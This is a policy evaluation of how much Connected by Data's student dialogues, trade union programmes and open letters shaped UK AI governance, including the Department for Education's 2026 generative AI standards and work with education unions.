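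The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) covered filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and testing more than nine months before the first workshop, so the students can take credit only for later changes. The department's updated version, *Generative AI* (2026), added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Much of the new text resembles what students said, with some large exceptions.

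| What students said | What the 2026 standards contain | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AI should encourage step-by-step learning, not give easy answers | Hints first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Close |
| Some wanted daily time limits or quotas | Default time limits, which teachers can override | Close |
| AI should not pretend to have feelings | No products that imply emotions or personhood | Close |
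| Some wanted AI to express uncertainty | No absolute or unjustified confidence | Close |
| AI tutors should never discuss personal issues | No prompting of such conversations, but products should detect distress and direct students to human help | Partial |
| Students should help to design and check tools | Testing with children, as in 2025; new expert oversight without a student role | Little new |
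| Tools should have official approval before use | No approval scheme; suppliers are responsible for assurance | None |

The close matches do not show that the students caused the changes. The Department for Education's slides from March 2026, *Generative AI in Education* (2026), list further expert interviews and a literature review alongside the student dialogue. At the summit, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, gave different reasons for different parts of the standards (*Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, official text). She credited students with the message that AI should support human relationships and not replace them. She cited experts and research for the rules on human-like AI, and high-profile cases involving self-harm for those on mental health.

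The Department for Education originally explained the update as a response to emerging risks and to changes in the Online Safety Act. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, says its chief executive and technology chief also helped the department develop and refine the standards. The dialogue closed only five weeks before publication, with Christmas in between.

The clearest omission from the standards is official approval, the students' most popular demand. They wanted someone other than the supplier to check each tool, but the standards leave assurance with the supplier. The DfE may have had good reasons, since an approval scheme would cost money and could delay useful products, but students had said they would accept delay.

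Monitoring is another difficulty. Under the new standards, products should record how long each student uses them, how often students ask AI to do their thinking, and how much they engage with it emotionally. The standards also limit who can see this information and how suppliers may use it. In the first three months of 2026, Connected by Data studied what students and others thought of such monitoring. By then the department had published the requirements or was about to, so it would have been more useful to ask earlier.

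On this evidence, the students probably strengthened the case for the new sections and may have influenced some of the wording. "Directly shaped" is a stronger claim than that. Connected by Data was more careful just after the launch, saying that many updates "reflect discussions" in the workshops and that these gave the standards a mandate from students (Connected by Data's *Department for Education (DfE)* reproduces the post). Drafts from before November 2025 would help to show how much influence the students had.

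Claire Bessant, a fellow of Connected by Data, and Anna Beckett, an associate, used a small grant to evaluate the student dialogue and found that student voice had reached a wide audience. This is believable, since Phillipson mentioned the dialogue in her speech and the summit's international audience watched a video of the students. But the finding does not establish whether the dialogue had any influence, and both evaluators had ties to the organisation they were assessing. The People's Panel had an independent evaluation, funded by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

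Some of the influence may have been local. Emma Darcy, director of technology for learning at Denbigh High School, said that the deliberation had directly affected how her school used AI. This is one school, and an enthusiastic one, but the people listening to students there can change the rules themselves.

The dialogue therefore did better than the Panel on the "powerful" test and worse on the deliberative one. It still gave students far less than ultimate control, because the standards are guidance and the department decided which of the students' views to adopt.

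### Specific questions and public resistance

Connected by Data concludes in its annual report that deliberation works best on an issue or tool that matters to the people taking part. The People's Panel and the student dialogue both fit that conclusion, but they also had different commissioners. Nobody at the Panel's presentation had the power to set up a global governing body, whereas the DfE could add time limits to a document it was already revising.

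A specific question can also exclude a more basic one, such as whether schools should use AI products at all. Setting product standards assumes that they will. A notable minority of students wanted a ban or very limited use, and a list of safety features cannot reflect that view. Hollis's advice to begin with the life people want would make it easier to raise, but officials would find the answers harder to use.

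The organisation's other lesson is that resistance to AI is significant. It describes people who avoid AI and even shun those who use it, and warns against treating them as late adopters. Survey figures from April 2026 in *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) give this some support. Only 30% of men and 18% of women said AI was positive for humanity. Two-thirds of employers expected it to create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 28% of the public. But many respondents were undecided, so a lack of enthusiasm should not count as refusal. People who do refuse AI may see little point in an exercise that can only adjust how an institution uses it.

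### A citizens' track

Connected by Data has also tried to take public participation into international talks. It helps convene the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), which first met in Paris in 2025. The second edition took place online and in New Delhi on 17 and 18 February 2026, alongside the India AI Impact Summit, with over 90 studies and projects and more than 250 participants. Only 27 people filled in the feedback form, and 92% of them said they had discovered ideas they could apply.

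Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, called PAIRS the only participatory, community-led space during the summit for issues missing from the main agenda. The praise also suggests that little had changed since Bletchley, where the public had also met at a side event.

The proposed remedy is the "Citizens' Track" that staff later promoted in Geneva. The campaign grew out of Connected by Data's advice to ISWE on how to raise money for a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI, which ISWE supports. Connected by Data now uses the student dialogue as evidence when it argues for citizens to have a voice in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Connected by Data's 2024 report on global deliberation had already proposed several models, including reviews of AI summits, like the People's Panel, and distributed dialogues, like the one in schools.

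A formal track could correct the Panel's worst practical fault, its timing, if citizens met before governments had decided what to agree on. But governments could still ignore the citizens' recommendations unless they also had to answer each one publicly.

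## Worker voice: the summit letter and the education unions programme

Trade unions are one of the few places where Connected by Data can find people who already have some power over decisions. A union has paying members and elected leaders, it negotiates regularly with employers that recognise it, and its members can strike. Most communities that AI affects have no such organisation. A citizens' panel usually disbands after it reports, and a government can ignore it with few consequences.

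Workers also see how a system performs in daily use. In *Building educator power to shape AI*, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British unions belong, quotes a union rep who has since left teaching. The rep found that AI helped somewhat with workload but not with job satisfaction, and was unsure how it affected students' learning. Mary Towers of the TUC told the Royal Academy of Engineering that workers are the true experts on their own roles. She added that they struggle to challenge harmful uses of AI, partly because employers reveal so little about how they use it.

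Adam Cantwell-Corn, Connected by Data's head of campaigns and policy, calls organised workers an "essential countervailing power" to technology companies, employers and government in the organisation's annual report. He thinks technology will be fair and effective only if somebody contests the decisions these groups make. Companies that sell AI and employers that buy it both gain when it is adopted quickly, and a government that wants cheaper public services may agree with them. Cantwell-Corn has a personal interest in the argument, since he has worked three days a week for the TUC since October 2025 and now has a permanent job there.

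### The letter to Rishi Sunak

On 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, the TUC and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla among the signatories.

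The union federations that signed the letter include the American AFL-CIO, which represents 12.5 million workers, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. These totals overlap because national federations belong to the international one. A federation's signature is also poor evidence that its members had read the letter or agreed with it.

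The signatories objected that the summit was taking place behind closed doors and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected that the agenda focused on remote "existential risks" from the most advanced systems, whose makers were helping to shape the rules. They wrote that people were already losing their jobs because of decisions by algorithms, and that lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode.

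The complaint about who was invited is stronger than the complaint about the summit's focus on existential risks. Sunak had said on 26 October that people need not lose sleep over these risks yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. That was a fair reason to spend two days on them, and calling them remote looks less convincing in 2026, when AI is far more capable.

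The signatories asked for affected communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a law or a permanent body, or say how many seats they wanted. The lack of detail probably made it easier for so many organisations to agree, but it gave the government no specific proposal to accept or refuse.

The government does not seem to have replied to the letter directly. Its clearest answer came four days before the letter, when Baroness O'Grady, a former head of the TUC, asked whether it would invite a TUC representative to the summit. In Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), the minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the summit was not focused on the labour market or workers' rights. He thanked unions for their analysis and said existing law protected people at work, but did not say whether the TUC would be invited.

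The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarises its consultation before the summit, a programme of 24 events with business, academia and civil society. It names techUK and the Founders Forum among the partners, but no union body. After the summit, an MP asked why the creative industries had been left out. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, answered that a two-day event could not include everybody (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

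The letter did attract media attention. The organisers' list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries, including the BBC's main evening news programmes. This was a success for Connected by Data, which wanted to change the public narrative.

The letter's effect on the summit is harder to establish. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, wrote in *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) that work was not on the formal agenda. But Abigail Gilbert, one of its directors, told Warwick Business School that the discussions at Bletchley had put far more emphasis on work. She credited an event that IFOW had helped to run. The American government was also raising the subject that week.

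In February 2024 the government again declined to pass new laws on AI at work, and the TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak, accused it of "ducking this issue" in *TUC – government is still “ducking the issue” of regulating AI at work* (2024).

### Seven workshops for nine unions

Union officers need to understand an AI product to negotiate over it, but most unions have no post dedicated to AI, and the work often falls to whoever is interested. Between September 2025 and April 2026, Connected by Data and the TUC ran a programme to build this expertise in education unions, with Ford Foundation funding. The TUC's *Lessons from education unions building power on AI* (2026) describes how it went.

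Eighteen national officers from nine unions took part. The unions represent teachers, lecturers, school leaders, support staff and educational psychologists. Some of the officers handled industrial relations and others wrote policy. They attended seven monthly workshops based on action learning, in which participants study a problem, agree on steps and try them before the next meeting.

The early sessions covered competing visions of AI in education and the state of government policy. At the third session, the officers heard from a director of Faculty, an AI company, and worked on a joint statement. An Oxford professor and an activist from the American Federation of Teachers then joined them to discuss collective bargaining. Later workshops covered AI policies in individual schools and the government's Schools White Paper, and the last was an evaluation of the programme.

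The nine unions issued their statement on 14 January 2026, according to the Scottish teachers' union EIS (2026). The version the TUC published, *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*, has a tenth signatory, the Welsh teachers' union UCAC. The unions accept that AI can complement human teaching, but they say it cannot fix underfunding, staff shortages or excessive workloads, and they want a say at every stage.

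| Stage | What the unions ask for | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| National policy | Early and continuing consultation; direct input into law and regulation; real decision-making power | Governments |
| Product design | Educators and unions involved from the start | Technology suppliers |
| Procurement | Policies written jointly, including through collective bargaining; time and authority to choose or reject tools | Schools, colleges and other employers |
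| Classroom use | Training and planning time; educators' control over teaching decisions | Employers, with support from government and suppliers |
| Evaluation | Evidence on relationships, inclusion, workload and wellbeing; power to pause or end harmful uses | Employers and whoever commissions the evaluation |

The power to pause or end a system goes well beyond any power the People's Panel or the student dialogue had. It would also help when a supplier changes a product after a school has adopted it, a problem Tennison raises. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether concerns were serious enough, or what would happen if teachers and school leaders disagreed.

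### What the programme has changed

The clearest changes are inside the unions. One participant became their team's first AI lead, and others said that policy and bargaining staff now worked together more. By the end of the programme, all nine unions had work under way, including guidance for negotiators, training for workplace reps and talks with governments over agreements. The group plans to keep meeting, and two unions have volunteered to chair.

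The programme did less for bargaining, although one of its aims was to help unions develop a bargaining strategy. The TUC says the group did not finish developing a common approach, partly because the participants represented such different jobs. The seven workshops also covered too many topics to go deeply into any, and officers with other duties often did little between meetings. The organisers encouraged them to report back on their work but did not require it.

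Several unions have used the joint statement in submissions to government inquiries, and it has informed their work with the Department for Education. It came out only five days before the department's updated safety standards, too late to have much influence on them. The TUC does not identify any policy that has changed as a result, or any agreement a union has reached with an employer. The programme had ended only three months before the TUC reported, and bargaining can take much longer. Most of the favourable evidence comes from participants' feedback to the organisers.

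Tennison's own conclusions, in *Ten lessons on public sector AI from our work with education unions* (2026), are more about public services than about unions. Tennison points out that schools have to deal with AI even if they buy none, because pupils use chatbots for homework and parents use them to write complaints. When schools do adopt AI, old equipment can create extra work for teachers, who may spend part of a lesson starting laptops and resetting passwords.

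She also warns that educational software records what is easy to measure, such as time on a task or the percentage of correct answers. Those numbers then appear on managers' dashboards and start to count for more than curiosity or trust, which are harder to measure. Teachers are well placed to notice the qualities that the software leaves out.

She thinks unions are particularly good at seeing longer-term effects. They notice when a supplier is collecting data that could later train a system to replace staff, and they ask where experienced workers will come from if AI takes over the tasks beginners learn from. An individual teacher who saves an hour on lesson planning has little reason to consider either issue.

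Connected by Data extended the approach to companies such as Royal Mail and BT by working with the Communication Workers' Union (CWU), which represents postal and telecoms workers. It helped to write workshop material and then handed the programme over to the union. The CWU has since run several workshops and held an AI action week in March 2026, and its members put forward AI motions for its general conference. This is good evidence that a union can continue the work without outside help, though the CWU is still some way from an agreement with an employer.

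Connected by Data has also worked on a toolkit for worker voice in Welsh public procurement. Procurement is a sensible place to intervene because a public body can set conditions before it signs a contract and has less leverage over the supplier afterwards. The education unions have made joint positions on procurement one of their next priorities.

### Whom do unions speak for?

About 22% of UK employees were union members in 2024, according to official statistics. The TUC puts membership at 49.9% in the public sector and 11.7% in the private sector, so a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm is less likely to be in a union than a teacher. Where a workplace has a recognised union, its agreement normally covers non-members too, but this doesn't help workers in workplaces without one.

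Unions at least have a clear answer to who may speak for a group, a question that was a serious problem for collective data rights. Members join by choice and can vote their leaders out. But that mandate comes from workers, and pupils, patients and benefit claimants have no vote.

School staff and pupils can have different interests in AI. A union might reasonably welcome AI marking because it cuts workload, yet Tennison reports that some pupils find it disrespectful when a teacher uses it on their work. Another tool could help pupils but threaten teaching assistants' jobs. The joint statement discusses students' best interests at length but contains no call for students or parents to have a say.

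One reply is that parents trust educators more than the alternatives. The TUC reports that in a December 2025 Survation survey of 1,251 UK parents, 38% ranked educators first when asked who should have the most weight in decisions about AI in education, compared with 18% for the government and 7% for technology companies. But 38% is not a majority, and trusting your child's teacher is different from trusting a union to negotiate. A better reply is that worker voice and public participation should go together. Connected by Data consulted students and unions during the same months, but in separate projects, so it did not test what happens when the two groups want different things.

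Unions may also fail to act as a counterweight. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, firstfish argues that technology companies are entering American public schools through the big teaching unions, including the American Federation of Teachers. British unions could face the same temptation if suppliers offer to pay for the training their members need.

Employers are more likely to worry about delay, because a school that waits for every union to agree may miss out on a useful tool. The unions reply that rushed deployment is also risky. Tennison agrees, saying that schools are adopting AI without evidence because of persistent selling, political pressure and a fear of missing out. The employers' concern is still partly valid for low-risk software, but an agreement that required full negotiation only for tools that affect jobs, monitoring or pupils' welfare would address much of it.

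### What the law requires in 2026

UK employers have no general duty to get workers' agreement before they introduce AI. In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that he could not confirm the timing of any AI bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). No statute specifically on AI at work appears to have passed since.

Older laws still apply. Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate unlawfully. Data protection law requires them to tell staff how they use personal data and to assess high-risk uses in advance, and it lets workers contest significant automated decisions that use their data. Employers must consult union safety representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology. If they propose 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days, they must also consult on those, whether or not AI is the reason.

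These duties mostly require employers to inform or consult, and leave the final decision to them. Even a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure gains the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the employer agrees to more. A union that wants a say over software has to negotiate for one, which is why the unfinished work on bargaining matters.

### The wider network

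Connected by Data started the Data and AI Civil Society Network as a broader attempt at a counterweight, so that campaigners, unions and researchers could share information and act together. The network meets online every month and had almost 150 people in its Signal messaging group by March 2026. Smaller groups on welfare technology and digital ID have grown out of it. Kate Jones, AI policy officer at the public services union UNISON, says she had to learn the subject from scratch and the network was vital in her first years.

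It has also helped campaigners to organise. In June 2025 Tim Davies circulated a letter through the network calling for public education about AI that went beyond technical skills (Davies (2025), in *Critical AI literacy for all*). More than 70 people and organisations signed, and a minister replied. In early 2026 the government launched its AI Skills Hub without involving community groups, which prompted a second letter with over 100 signatories.

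Running the network has been harder than getting people to join. Tennison wrote in March 2026 that Connected by Data was struggling to find others to lead it or even do the basic administration. She could not tell whether the monthly meetings were not useful enough or everyone assumed her staff would keep doing the work. She hopes the planned closure will prompt someone to step forward. The Signal group is busy enough that it may well survive without an organiser, but the meetings probably need one. Unions could pay for one out of members' subscriptions, though they would have to prioritise this over other demands on their staff.
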